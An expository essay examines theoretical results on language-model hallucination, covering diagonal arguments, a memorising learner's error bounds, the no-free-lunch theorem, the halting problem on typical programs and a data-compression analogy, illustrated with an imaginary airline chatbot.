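Wang and colleagues ran a similar test in which the models had to list every possible order of a few random three-character strings. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1 all gave complete lists for five strings, which have 120 orders. For six strings, with 720 orders, GPT-4o covered 84.9 per cent on average, o1-mini 34.1 per cent and o1 13.6 per cent. For seven strings, with 5,040 orders, all three covered less than 1 per cent, because they replied with instructions or code instead of the list. The pattern was similar when the models had to list all combinations of the strings, essentially the task that Xu and colleagues had set.

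o1 was much better than GPT-4o at the satisfiability problems, so it should have done better here too if computing power were the obstacle. Its low score may partly reflect a tendency to avoid producing long lists. Writing a program is the sensible reply to such a request, and a few lines of code can list the 128 strings that GPT-4 failed to list.

Other tests suggest that models make mistakes in keeping track of items in long inputs. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes tasks such as counting words in a paragraph, which become more tedious as the text grows but no harder to understand. Models overlooked words in long paragraphs. One task in *LongReasonArena* (2025) was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total. The model under test failed completely once the list had 1,000 numbers, and its reasoning showed mistakes in looking up numbers,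 not in arithmetic.

Results from 2026 are similar. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to grade how well other language models had understood the problems they got wrong. The better models scored above 4.0 for terminology and output format but between 2.96 and 3.98 for applying the rules step by step. This evidence is weak because it relies on one model's judgement of others, but it agrees with the counting tests in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026). Among the 697 incorrect reasoning traces in those tests, models counted past the true end in 96 and stopped at a round number in 125.

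Running out of tokens also contributed to the failures. On counts too large for a model to handle reliably, traces that led to a correct answer used a median of about 2,100 reasoning tokens. Traces that ended without any number used a median of about 6,400, and nearly all of them hit the length limit. But a higher limit might not be enough. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that even with an unlimited budget, a model listing items freely would miss some, because it has no fixed order for checking whether the list is complete. The paper proposes using an ordinary algorithm to work through the cases in order and give the model one small piece at a time.

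### What databases and other tools change

Besides an algorithm that controls the model, Xu and colleagues consider outside help from knowledge bases, search engines, calculators and code interpreters. They call Theorem 3 "inapplicable" to models with these extra sources of information. They regard such tools as a promising way to reduce hallucination but leave open how well they work at scale.

But a model with tools is still a program. Suppose the imaginary airline puts its chatbot, a copy of its rulebook and a code interpreter on one computer, which stops any code that runs for more than a minute. The whole system always replies, so it is a computable function from questions to answers. The diagonal argument therefore applies, and there is a ground truth on which the system errs infinitely often.

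Whether a rulebook helps a chatbot depends on whether the ground truth is fixed before or after the rulebook is written. An adversary who has read the rulebook can always invent a ground truth that contradicts it. But a real airline decides its baggage rules before writing them down, so a correct rulebook contains the information the chatbot needs. The theorem guarantees that some ground truth contradicts the rulebook, but this could be another airline's rules, which this airline's passengers have no reason to ask about. A code interpreter helps with arithmetic in the same way, since a short program can do sums.

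With live web search, the same question can get different replies on different days, so the system is no longer a function of the prompt alone. If the current state of the web is treated as part of the input, the system is a function of its input again, and the same argument applies.

Shi and colleagues make a stronger claim for retrieval (looking up relevant documents before answering). They model it as an *oracle*, an imaginary device in computability theory that correctly answers every question of some kind, even if no program could. In their "oracle escape" theorem, they state that for some ground truth, every ordinary model errs but a model with the oracle never does. The proof that the model with the oracle never errs is very short, because they define the ground truth as the oracle's answers and the model repeats them.

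This is valid, but it doesn't show that looking things up in a real database eliminates errors. A database holds finitely many documents, some of which may be wrong, and the model has to find the right one and read it correctly. Shi and colleagues explain that scaling up a model can't overcome uncomputability because "A larger Turing Machine is still a Turing Machine". Adding a finite database can't overcome it either, because the combined system is still equivalent to a Turing machine.

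Their own experiment shows that a database differs from an oracle because how well retrieval works depends on what the database contains. They tested a small model, Mistral-7B, with 1,000 queries about invented scientific facts, such as that the element aurorium is a room-temperature superconductor. With retrieval alone, the model answered about 98.6 per cent correctly. When 15 per cent of the data was noise, its score fell to 76.5 per cent. A version that was also trained on its most frequently retrieved facts scored 92.3 per cent with the same amount of noise.

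Shi and colleagues also recommend that high-stakes tasks be within the computational class of the system that performs them. This is a sensible minimum, but a chatbot can still get questions about baggage allowances wrong, even though they are within the computational class of almost any computer.

### Why random choices do not help

Random choices don't let a model compute anything that an ordinary program can't. As in the argument about the halting problem, the program can work out which answer the model is more likely to give and always give that one. If the model tosses three coins before it answers a yes-or-no question, the program can run it on all eight possible results of the tosses and count the answers. If the model needs an unknown number of tosses, the program can try longer and longer sequences until one answer has more than half of the total probability.

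Randomness does help against some adversaries. In one theorem, Shi and colleagues construct a ground truth that accepts every answer to a chosen question except the one the model is most likely to give. If the model is equally likely to give any of 1,000 possible answers, it errs on that question only once in 1,000 attempts on average.

A stricter ground truth removes this advantage when there are infinitely many possible answers. On any input, a model can give at most 100 answers with a probability of at least 1 per cent each, because probabilities add up to at most 1. The first i models on a list therefore have at most 100i such answers between them on input i. If the only acceptable answer to input i is some other string, each of those models has less than a 1 per cent chance of giving it. Every random model on the list then fails more than 99 per cent of the time on all but finitely many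 inputs.

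## Proof that the probability of error can be made small

The arguments so far concern the number of inputs on which a model errs, regardless of how often those inputs occur. Suzuki and colleagues take the input distribution into account and prove that a single training method can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. An adversary may still choose any ground truth, even an uncomputable one, and may now also choose the input distribution. Suzuki and colleagues choose the training method and the kind of data it receives. One working method is enough to counter a claim about all methods and all datasets. The proof holds even though their method would make a useless chatbot.

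### The conditions of the theorem

Their main result, Theorem 21, requires qualified training data, which means that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution in use and the answers are always acceptable. The formal definition also requires that each answer depend only on its own input. The imaginary airline would meet these conditions with a random sample of real passenger messages, each paired with a reply that the airline's rules allow. Suzuki and colleagues admit that perfect answers are a strong assumption, but say the argument essentially still works if the most common answer to each input is acceptable.

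The theorem also requires enough data. Let T be a training set of m examples, and let 𝔄(T) be the model that the training method 𝔄 produces from it. The aim is that

$$\Pr_T\big(\text{error mass of } \mathfrak{A}(T) < \varepsilon_H\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \varepsilon_T.$$

Here $\varepsilon_H$ is the tolerance for the error mass and $\varepsilon_T$ is the tolerance for drawing an unrepresentative training set. Theorem 21 gives two guarantees, which differ in whether anyone can work out a sufficient m beforehand.

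Under a *uniform* guarantee, one value of m is enough for every distribution in some family, so the airline could calculate it before collecting any messages. Suzuki and colleagues prove this for families in which inputs are short often enough. For each length n, the airline must know a lower bound on the probability that a message has at most n characters, and these bounds must approach 1 as n grows. For example, it might know that at least 90 per cent of messages have at most 200 characters and at least 99 per cent have at most 1,000. It could estimate such figures from its message logs without understanding the messages.

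A *non-uniform* guarantee covers every input distribution, but the sufficient m depends on the distribution. If the airline knows nothing about the length of its messages, it can keep collecting examples and be sure of reaching its target eventually, but it can't calculate how many it will need. It can still estimate the current model's error rate by testing it on fresh messages.

The non-uniform guarantee follows from the uniform one. Every distribution has some true probability of producing an input of at most n characters, and these probabilities can serve as the lower bounds even if nobody knows them. Under each guarantee, the same m suffices for every ground truth.

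### A learner that only memorises

The proof uses a training method called the "Rote Memorizer", which stores each training answer under its input. If an input comes up again with a different answer, the later answer replaces the earlier one, which does no harm because both are acceptable. The trained model looks up each new input and returns the stored answer if it finds an exact match, or the empty string if it doesn't.

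Suzuki and colleagues describe in prose a learner that stores only inputs below a certain length, but the learner in their pseudocode stores every input. The length limit is needed only in the analysis. The same learner therefore works for every distribution, and the airline needs to know about message lengths only if it wants to calculate m in advance.

The memoriser's model is a finite table with a default reply, so it is computable even if the ground truth isn't. The training examples supply answers that no program could produce for every input, much as the imaginary oracle did in the argument about retrieval. The theorem assumes that someone can provide these answers.

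The airline with four questions illustrates the two tolerances. Baggage makes up 60 per cent of its messages, refunds 30 per cent, seat changes 9.9 per cent and cellos 0.1 per cent, and we assume that passengers always use the same wording for each. To get its error mass below 1 per cent, the memoriser needs at least one example of each of the first three questions, but not of the cello question. The probability that 45 random messages include none about seats is $0.901^{45}$, or about 0.9 per cent, and the probability that they include none about baggage or none about refunds is negligible. So 45 examples are enough when both tolerances are 1 per cent. The tolerance on error mass covers wrong answers to the cello question, and the other tolerance covers the chance that the sample includes no seat questions.

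Passengers vary their wording, and the memoriser can't handle any change. If the training data contains "Can I bring a guitar?" and a passenger types "can i bring a guitar", the reply is blank. Under any ground truth that rejects blanks, the memoriser errs on every string it has not stored, so its error set is infinite, as the negative theorem requires.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, discusses almost the same learner under the name Memorize. It returns the most common answer stored for an input, or a fixed default if none is stored. The book says that Memorize "lacks the aspect of generalization", meaning that it doesn't use the examples it has seen to predict answers to new inputs. An earlier chapter uses it as an example of overfitting, which means doing well on the training data and badly elsewhere.

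Even so, Memorize has a guarantee much like the non-uniform one in Theorem 21. An exercise in the textbook outlines a proof that, for any distribution on a countable set of inputs, enough examples make the probability of an unseen input arbitrarily small. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this kind of guarantee *consistency*. (Their "nonuniform learnability" is a different guarantee, in which the m that suffices may depend on the function to be learned but not on the distribution.) The non-uniform part of Theorem 21 is therefore close to a result already in textbooks.

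Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David regard consistency as a very weak requirement, and show that other learners can easily be made consistent. If the error of a learner's result can be bounded, one can keep the result when the bound is small enough and otherwise fall back on memorising. This combination is consistent no matter how poor the original learner is. An airline choosing between two chatbots would therefore learn very little from knowing that one was trained by a consistent method.

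### Long inputs and unseen short inputs

The memoriser can err only on inputs that are missing from its training data. Statisticians call the total probability of these inputs the *missing mass*. The uniform guarantee is proved by finding an m large enough to make the missing mass small.

First choose a length n such that inputs longer than n characters have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon_H/2$. Then

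$$\text{error mass} \ \le\ \Pr(\text{S is longer than } n) \;+\; \Pr(\text{S has length at most } n \text{ and is unseen}).$$

The choice of n ensures that long inputs contribute at most half of the permitted probability of error. The proof counts every long input as an error, although the memoriser may have stored some of them.

It remains to keep the contribution of short inputs below $\varepsilon_H/2$. If the alphabet has |Σ| characters, the number of strings with at most n characters is

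$$k = 1 + |\Sigma| + |\Sigma|^2 + \dots + |\Sigma|^n = \frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}-1}{|\Sigma|-1} \ \le\ |\Sigma|^{n+1}.$$

Suzuki and colleagues sort these strings by probability. In a slightly simpler version of their argument, a short string is rare if its probability is below $\varepsilon_H/(2k)$, and common otherwise. There are at most k rare strings, so their total probability is less than $\varepsilon_H/2$. The memoriser can miss them all and still meet its target if it has seen all the common strings.

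A common string has a probability of at least $\varepsilon_H/(2k)$ of turning up in each example. The probability that it is absent from all m examples is therefore at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon_H}{2k}\right)^m \le\ e^{-m\varepsilon_H/(2k)}.$$

There are at most k common strings. The probability that at least one of them is absent can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being absent, so it is at most $k\,e^{-m\varepsilon_H/(2k)}$. This is no more than $\varepsilon_T$ if m is at least $(2k/\varepsilon_H)\ln(k/\varepsilon_T)$. Replacing k with the larger number $|\Sigma|^{n+1}$ gives the condition at the end of the proof by Suzuki and colleagues:

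$$m \ >\ \frac{2\,|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\varepsilon_H}\,\ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{n+1}}{\varepsilon_T}.$$

Their Proposition 26, which states the result formally, has |Σ\*| where it should have |Σ|. Since Σ\*, the set of all strings, is infinite, the printed formula would require infinitely many examples. This is only a misprint, and the slides of Suzuki's talk have |Σ|.

Reducing $\varepsilon_T$, the permitted probability of a bad training set, requires little extra data because $\varepsilon_T$ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing $\varepsilon_H$ requires much more. Halving it doubles m even if n stays the same, and n may have to grow too, because the probability of long inputs must then fit within a smaller tolerance. Increasing n by one character multiplies m by slightly more than the size of the alphabet.

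### The size of the training set

Suppose that passengers write only in lower-case letters and spaces, which makes 27 characters, and that at least 99.5 per cent of their messages have at most 20 characters. "can i bring a guitar" has exactly 20. Let both tolerances be 0.01. Then $27^{21}$ is about $1.14 \times 10^{30}$, and the condition becomes

$$m \ >\ \frac{2 \times 1.14 \times 10^{30}}{0.01} \times \ln\frac{1.14 \times 10^{30}}{0.01} \ \approx\ 2.29 \times 10^{32} \times 73.8 \ \approx\ 1.7 \times 10^{34}.$$

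Meta says it trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token were a separate question with a correct answer, the dataset would be about $10^{21}$ times too small.

The formula gives somewhat more pairs than necessary. Using the exact number of short strings, k, instead of $27^{21}$ reduces the requirement to about $6 \times 10^{32}$ pairs, which is still unachievable. If the airline had to allow for a more realistic 100 characters instead of 20, the formula would give about $2.5 \times 10^{149}$ pairs.

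These figures are so large because they have to hold for every distribution that satisfies the length condition. The airline with four questions needed only 45 examples because we knew how often each question came up. If we knew only that there were four possible questions, the same method of proof would give about 2,400 examples, since the probabilities might be ones that require more examples. In the guitar example, we know only that most messages are among about $4.4 \times 10^{28}$ short strings, nearly all of them gibberish, and the proof has to allow for passengers sending any of them.

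Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the sufficient data size "can be huge". They set out to answer the diagonal argument within its own theoretical framework, not to say how much data a language model needs.

### Why a cleverer learner would not help

In the worst case, no learner can do much better than the memoriser, even though almost any other learner would at least try to answer a new question. This follows from the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove for yes-or-no questions. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, has formalised the theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

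Suppose that a learner has to predict whether passengers may take a guitar, a surfboard, a bicycle or a cat into the cabin, and that passengers ask about all four equally often. There are $2^4 = 16$ possible answer keys. The learner sees the answers for the guitar and the cat. Four keys agree with those answers, one for each combination of answers for the surfboard and the bicycle. Any prediction for the surfboard is right under two of these keys and wrong under the other two, and the same is true of the bicycle. On average over these four keys, the learner gets one question in four wrong. Under at least one of them it is wrong at least that often, so an adversary who knows how the learner works can choose that key.

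The general proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and a training set of m examples, which can cover at most half of them. For any unseen input, the possible answer keys form pairs that differ only on that input. The training data is the same under both keys in a pair, so the learner makes the same prediction under both and is wrong under exactly one. It therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs on average, so its average error mass is at least one quarter. From this, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive that under some answer key, the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error mass of one eighth or more.

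Yes-or-no questions are kind to a guesser. Suzuki and colleagues extend the theorem to questions with p possible answers, for which the expected error mass under the worst key is at least

$$\frac{p-1}{2p}.$$

This bound is 0.25 for two possible answers and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches one half as the number of possible answers, p, grows. A language model can return any string, so p has no upper limit. They therefore conclude in Theorem 27 that, for any training method and any fixed number of examples, some ground truth and input distribution leave an expected error mass of at least one half. The error mass is also at least one quarter with a probability of at least one in three.

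The figure of one half comes from using a pool of inputs only twice as large as the training set. If the adversary spreads the probability evenly over 100 times as many inputs as there are training examples, the learner has seen at most 1 per cent of them, and the expected error mass can be close to 99 per cent.

This explains why the uniform guarantee needs information about length. Without it, an adversary who knows m can always find a larger pool of inputs by using longer strings. A lower bound on the probability of short inputs prevents this, because there are finitely many short strings. Suzuki and colleagues don't consider the condition a practical obstacle, since the airline can easily measure message lengths.

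Theorem 27 is consistent with the non-uniform guarantee, which covers every distribution, because the two results fix the distribution and the number of examples in different orders, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain. In the no-free-lunch theorem, the adversary sees the number of examples and then picks a distribution that is too spread out for it. In the non-uniform guarantee, the distribution is fixed first and the number of examples can then be as large as necessary. With N equally likely questions, for example, the memoriser needs about 4.6N examples to bring its expected error mass down to 1 per cent, so no single number of examples is enough for every N.

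Theorem 29 applies the same reasoning to a learner that does have information about length. In the guitar example, an adversary could make all $4.4 \times 10^{28}$ short strings equally likely. Any learner with fewer than about $2.2 \times 10^{28}$ examples would then have seen fewer than half of them, and for some ground truth its expected error mass would be at least one half. So in the worst case, even the best possible learner needs more than $10^{28}$ examples. The theorem as printed covers training sets up to the size of the whole pool, while the no-free-lunch theorem behind it covers only those up to half that size, but this factor of two makes no practical difference.

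Suzuki and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs almost as much data as their trivial one. The two figures in the guitar example, $2.2 \times 10^{28}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{34}$, differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, partly because the smaller is for an error mass of one half and the larger for 1 per cent. Both grow exponentially with input length, and neither is remotely achievable.

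### A shortage of information

The no-free-lunch theorem holds however much computing power the learner has. Even a learner that could solve the halting problem would do no better on the guitar, the surfboard, the bicycle and the cat, because the missing answers are not in its data and do not follow from it. For some learning problems, success depends on whether the learner has to be computable. Suzuki and colleagues note that this does not affect their results, since the memoriser is computable and the no-free-lunch theorem covers uncomputable learners too.

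The adversary doesn't need an uncomputable ground truth either. The bad answer key covers a finite set of inputs, so a program can store it in a table and return a blank for everything else. That program is a language model in the sense of the theorems, and it never errs if blanks are the accepted answers outside the table. So a perfect model exists, unlike in the negative theorem, where no model matches the ground truth, but the learner can't tell it apart from the other models that agree with the training data.

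A learner needs some prior knowledge of the task to choose between those models. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David draw the same conclusion. They also show that if a learner knows the right function is in a given finite list, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose that each question to the airline has a single correct answer, and that some program of at most a million bits (125 kilobytes) answers every question correctly. The learner can pick any program of that size that agrees with all the examples. Call a program bad if its error mass is above 1 per cent. A bad program agrees with each new example with a probability below 0.99, so it is very unlikely to agree with millions of them. There are fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}001}$ candidates, and about 70 million examples are enough to make it 99 per cent certain that no bad program remains. This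 holds for messages of any length and for any input distribution. The memoriser needed more than $10^{26}$ times as many examples for messages of mostly 20 characters or fewer.

Even when a suitable assumption reduces the data needed to a feasible amount, finding a program that fits the examples can take an impossible amount of computing time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that even for programs of up to 1,000 bits, trying every candidate would mean going through far more programs than there are atoms in the visible universe. A practical learner therefore needs an assumption that also lets it find a fitting program quickly.

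### The structure of real language

Suzuki and colleagues respond similarly to worries about data size. They say that the enormous figures do not show that real language models need so much data. They consider a worst-case analysis with no assumptions about language too pessimistic for typical uses, and say theorists need assumptions that reflect how natural language behaves. They add that developers must use the properties of language instead of trying to succeed in every possible setting, or their models will do no better than the memoriser.

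This is plausible. Passengers' messages are a tiny, highly patterned subset of all strings, and many differently worded questions have the same answer. A person who knows the answer to "Can I bring a guitar?" doesn't need a separate example for "can i bring a guitar". Language models also routinely handle such variations, which they couldn't do if they only memorised.

Other theorists also consider worst-case guarantees too pessimistic. According to *A Theory of Universal Learning*, the standard theory's focus on the worst case seems to hide important features of practical learning problems. The paper studies how fast a learner's error falls as the data grows, with bounds that may depend on the distribution. But these bounds apply to distributions consistent with a given class of functions, so even this less pessimistic theory assumes something about what there is to learn.

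Theorem 21 contains no such assumption. Suzuki and colleagues left it out deliberately because, they say, it would be difficult to find good mathematical assumptions that natural language satisfies. The omission strengthens their answer to the diagonal argument, since the theorem holds for every ground truth. It also means that the theorem can't support the claim that a real model will reach a low error mass with a realistic amount of data. If that claim is true, it is because of structure that the theorem does not assume.

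The same gap affects the practical advice in Suzuki's talk: "We should simply continue to improve the dataset and algorithm!" The theorem supports the advice about data, at least in the limit. For the memoriser, an extra correct example can lower the error mass but never raise it. But Theorem 29 shows that without assumptions about language, a better algorithm brings little improvement in the worst case. The expectation that better algorithms will help rests on experience with real models and real text.

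A learner that exploits structure also makes a different kind of error. After many examples about guitars, violins and trumpets, it might infer that passengers may bring any musical instrument on board as hand luggage. It would then answer correctly about a ukulele it has never seen. But if the airline requires passengers to buy a separate seat for a cello, the learner would give a fluent but false answer about cellos, where the memoriser would have returned a blank.

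## Why an infinite error set can be rare or common

Infinitely many probabilities can add up to very little if they shrink fast enough. Number the strings $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, and let $s_i$ occur with probability $1/2^{i+1}$. The first string then makes up half of all inputs, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, and the total is 1. Now take a model that is right on the first k strings and wrong on every later one, which is the best that model k can do under the ground truth in the second theorem of Xu and colleagues. Its error mass is

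$$\frac{1}{2^{k+1}} + \frac{1}{2^{k+2}} + \frac{1}{2^{k+3}} + \dots = \frac{1}{2^k}.$$

For k = 0 the model is always wrong. For k = 10 it is wrong about once in a thousand inputs, and for k = 20 about once in a million. The error set is infinite in all three cases.

Suzuki and colleagues use almost the same example to explain why the two theorems are compatible. They give the number i probability $(1/2)^i$, starting from i = 0, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. Halving each one gives the distribution above.

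Under a different distribution, the same model is wrong on every input that occurs. Let k = 20, and suppose that the first 20 strings never occur, while $s_{20}$ has probability one half, $s_{21}$ a quarter and so on. The error mass is now 1, although the ground truth hasn't changed. If a fraction q of inputs come from the later strings and the rest from the first 20, the error mass is q, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. We therefore can't infer anything about a model's error mass from the fact that its error set is infinite.

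### What holds for every ground truth and every model

For any ground truth and any input distribution, some model has a small error mass, as long as each input has an acceptable output. The probabilities of $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on add up to 1, so for some finite N, the first N strings have a total probability above 99.9 per cent. A table with an acceptable answer to each of those N strings, and a blank for everything else, has an error mass below 0.1 per cent. The same argument works for any other positive tolerance. Like the memoriser's table, this one is computable even if the ground truth isn't. The argument shows only that a good table exists; to find one from examples, a learner needs the data that the positive theorem assumes.

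A ground truth can just as easily make a given model fail. For any model h, let the only acceptable output for an input s be the string that follows h(s) in the numbered list of all strings. Then h is wrong on every input, so its error mass is 1 under every distribution. This ground truth is computable because h is.

No single ground truth can keep the error mass of all models above the same positive level, because for any such level, some table has a smaller error mass. This includes the ground truth in the negative theorem of Suzuki and colleagues, under which every model errs infinitely often. Under that ground truth, every model has a positive error mass if every string has a positive probability, but that mass can be arbitrarily small for some models.

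How often errors occur also depends on whether the model or the distribution is chosen first. An adversary who can inspect a finished model can put all the probability on the model's error set. In the positive theorem, the adversary has to choose the distribution before training.

### Programs that are easy to judge

No probability distribution can treat all strings alike, because equal probabilities for infinitely many strings would add up to either zero or infinity, not 1. Mathematicians instead calculate the share of errors among all inputs of a given size, or up to that size, and examine how it changes as the size grows. This is a harder test for a finite table, because the share of inputs it covers shrinks toward zero. Several groups have applied this test to the halting problem, and their results depend on which programs they count.

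In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006) count programs for a Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer on which computability theory is based. A head moves along a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A program has n states. For each state and symbol, it specifies what the head writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next or whether the machine halts. In this version, the row has a left end, where the head starts. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the computation stops, which Hamkins and Miasnikov count as not halting.

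Nearly all programs with many states end with the head falling off the tape. The first few steps of a random program of this size almost always lead to states it has not used before. In a new state, the head is equally likely to move left or right, so it follows a random walk. Half of all programs fall off at the first step. A random walk of this kind has about a 92 per cent chance of falling off within 100 steps, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that it eventually falls off with probability 1.

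One can therefore judge a program with n states by running it for n steps and checking whether it falls off the tape. This method settles a share of programs that approaches 100 per cent as n grows. Even a model that always answered "It doesn't halt", without reading the program, would have an error rate that approaches zero, although it would be wrong about infinitely many programs.

This proof works only if the row of cells has a left end, because the head can't fall off a row that is infinite in both directions. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, describe the question for machines with a two-way infinite row as still open. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved a much weaker result for every kind of Turing machine. About 13.5 per cent of programs with many states contain no instruction to halt, so it is easy to tell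 that they never halt.

Real programming languages can make the problem easy for equally trivial reasons. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler studied BF in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005). BF has only eight characters, two of which are brackets that have to match. About 15 per cent of all 10-character strings are well-formed BF programs, but fewer than 1 per cent of 100-character strings are. If malformed strings count as programs that never halt, then "It doesn't halt" is again the right answer for almost every long string.

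### Programs that stay hard to judge

The result changes when Köhler and colleagues count only well-formed BF programs. They prove that there is a fixed positive error rate that every method meets or exceeds at infinitely many sizes, measured over pairs of a program and an input.

Their proof uses the fact that every BF program has many equivalents. BF skips a loop if the current cell contains 0, and every cell contains 0 at the start, so adding any well-formed loop to the front of a program doesn't change what the program does. The equivalents of any one program make up at least a fixed share of all longer programs, so the equivalents of a program designed to contradict a given method, as in Turing's proof, are never rare.

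Bienvenu and colleagues obtain a similar result for programming languages they call optimal, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest program for it in any other language. They show that, for every method of judging whether programs halt, the error rate stays above some positive level once the programs are long enough.

Their argument relies on counting the programs that halt. If a method errs on only one in $2^d$ of the programs with at most n bits, the number it judges to halt is within about $2^{n-d}$ of the true number, and a correction of about n − d bits would make it exact. The true number holds a lot of information, because anyone who knew it could work out which programs halt by running them all side by side until that many had halted. Bienvenu and colleagues show that no description of this number can be much shorter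 than n bits. The correction must therefore be nearly n bits long, so d can't be large and the error rate can't be close to zero. They extend the result to methods that toss coins.

Neither proof gives a figure for the minimum error rate, which could be one in ten or one in a trillion. Bienvenu and colleagues also show that for any tolerance, some method keeps its error rate within that tolerance at infinitely many lengths, though it may do badly at others.

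An undecidable problem can have any share of hard cases. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove this by spreading the members of an undecidable set thinly among easy cases. For example, a list could have halting questions at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and simple sums everywhere else. No program answers the whole list correctly, but only 1,000 of the first million questions are about halting.

These results concern every possible program, and most possible programs are nothing like the ones people write. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from a 2025 competition for software verification tools. Some were real code and others targeted particular algorithms. The models had to decide whether each program halts on all inputs. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 65.6 per cent of the programs. They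 scored the models with F1, which is 1 for perfect results and falls with both false alarms and missed cases. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that halt and 0.97 for those that may not, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.49.

GPT-5 therefore answered most of this set correctly, although no program can solve the problem in general. The set is not a fair sample of difficulty, because it includes only programs whose behaviour is already known. The models also did worse on longer programs. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run forever, its proof passed an automatic check only 41 per cent of the time.

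### The universal distribution

Counting all strings of a given length equally gives most of the weight to gibberish. Li and Vitányi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, study a distribution that favours simple strings instead. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that returns the string x, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The *universal distribution* gives x the weight

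$$m(x) = 2^{-K(x)}.$$

These weights add up to at most 1, and Li and Vitányi assign any remainder to an extra "undefined" outcome. A string of a million a's has a fairly high probability because a short program can print it, whereas a string of a million random letters has a negligible probability because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself.

Li and Vitányi prove that for any algorithm that always halts, the average running time on inputs of length n under the universal distribution is at least a fixed fraction of the worst-case running time. One of their examples is Quicksort, a common sorting method. Its number of steps is proportional to n log n on average when n items are in random order, but to n² in the worst case, which typically occurs when the list is already sorted or nearly sorted. Such lists are a tiny share of all possible lists, but they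 are easy to describe, so the universal distribution gives them enough weight to make the average proportional to n² as well.

The general proof uses the same idea. "The first input of length n on which this algorithm takes longest" is a short description of a worst case, and a program can find that input by trying all inputs of length n. The universal distribution therefore gives that input at least a fixed share of the total probability of all inputs of length n, however large n is.

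The theorem is about time and memory, but the argument also works for errors if the ground truth is computable, because "the first input of length n on which this model errs" is an equally short description. Under the universal distribution, if a model errs on even one input at every length, its error rate at each length stays above some fixed positive level. The argument does not carry over directly to the halting problem, because a program that searches for a model's errors has to compute the right answers.

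A finite table can still have a small error mass under this distribution. It fails only on inputs late in the list of strings, and even if it fails on all of them, their total probability is small.

Li and Vitányi argue that the universal distribution is more relevant in practice than one that makes all inputs of a given length equally likely. They say it is a good estimate of the real distribution if all we know is that some algorithm generates the inputs. Lists in real use are indeed often nearly sorted. But the estimate is good only up to a constant factor, which can be as large as $2^k$, where $k$ is the number of bits needed to describe the real distribution. If describing what the imaginary airline's passengers type takes 1,000 bits, the factor can be about $10^{301}$. The airline can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's error mass on its passengers' inputs from the model's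 error mass under the universal distribution.

### A comparison with data compression

Suzuki and colleagues admit that mathematics can't settle whether rare errors are acceptable, and that the answer may depend on the application. They cite a precedent from information theory, Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the limit on how far one can compress data when a small risk of failure is allowed.

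Suppose a sensor sends messages of 1,000 symbols, each of which is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. There are $2^{1000}$ possible messages, so a code that covers all of them needs 1,000 bits. But a typical message contains about 100 ones, and fewer than one message in 10,000 contains more than 140. A code that covers only the messages with at most 140 ones needs 580 bits. By Shannon's theorem, longer messages need only slightly more than 0.469 bits per symbol, with an arbitrarily small probability of failure.

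The shorter code fails on nearly all of the $2^{1000}$ possible messages, and engineers accept this because those messages hardly ever occur. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can be negligible in the same sense, at least in applications where information theory causes no practical problems. The comparison supports their main point that the number of inputs on which a system fails is not by itself a reason for concern.

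The coding example is less helpful for judging a real chatbot. The designer of a code knows how often 1s occur and chooses which messages the code will fail on. An airline can estimate what its passengers ask, but it doesn't choose which questions its chatbot gets wrong and mostly doesn't know which ones they are.

The encoder can also count the ones to recognise a message that it can't compress, and then send that message in full with a marker in front. The memoriser in the positive theorem can similarly tell when an input is not in its table. A chatbot that wrongly tells a passenger that a cello may travel as hand luggage has no similar way to detect its error. For yes-or-no questions about halting, no program can perfectly detect wrong answers, because it could reverse them and so solve the halting problem.

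### What people ask chatbots

How often hard questions come up in practice depends on what people type. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated system to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT messages by topic. The sample came from 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, while computer programming made up a relatively small share. The study covers ChatGPT's consumer product up to July 2025, so messages to an airline's own chatbot could be very different.

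The labels in such studies are uncertain. Another study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and compares its automated labels with human ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the labels scored 0.82 on whether a conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, but only 0.55 on the user's intent. Only 35 per cent of the system's self-expression labels were correct.

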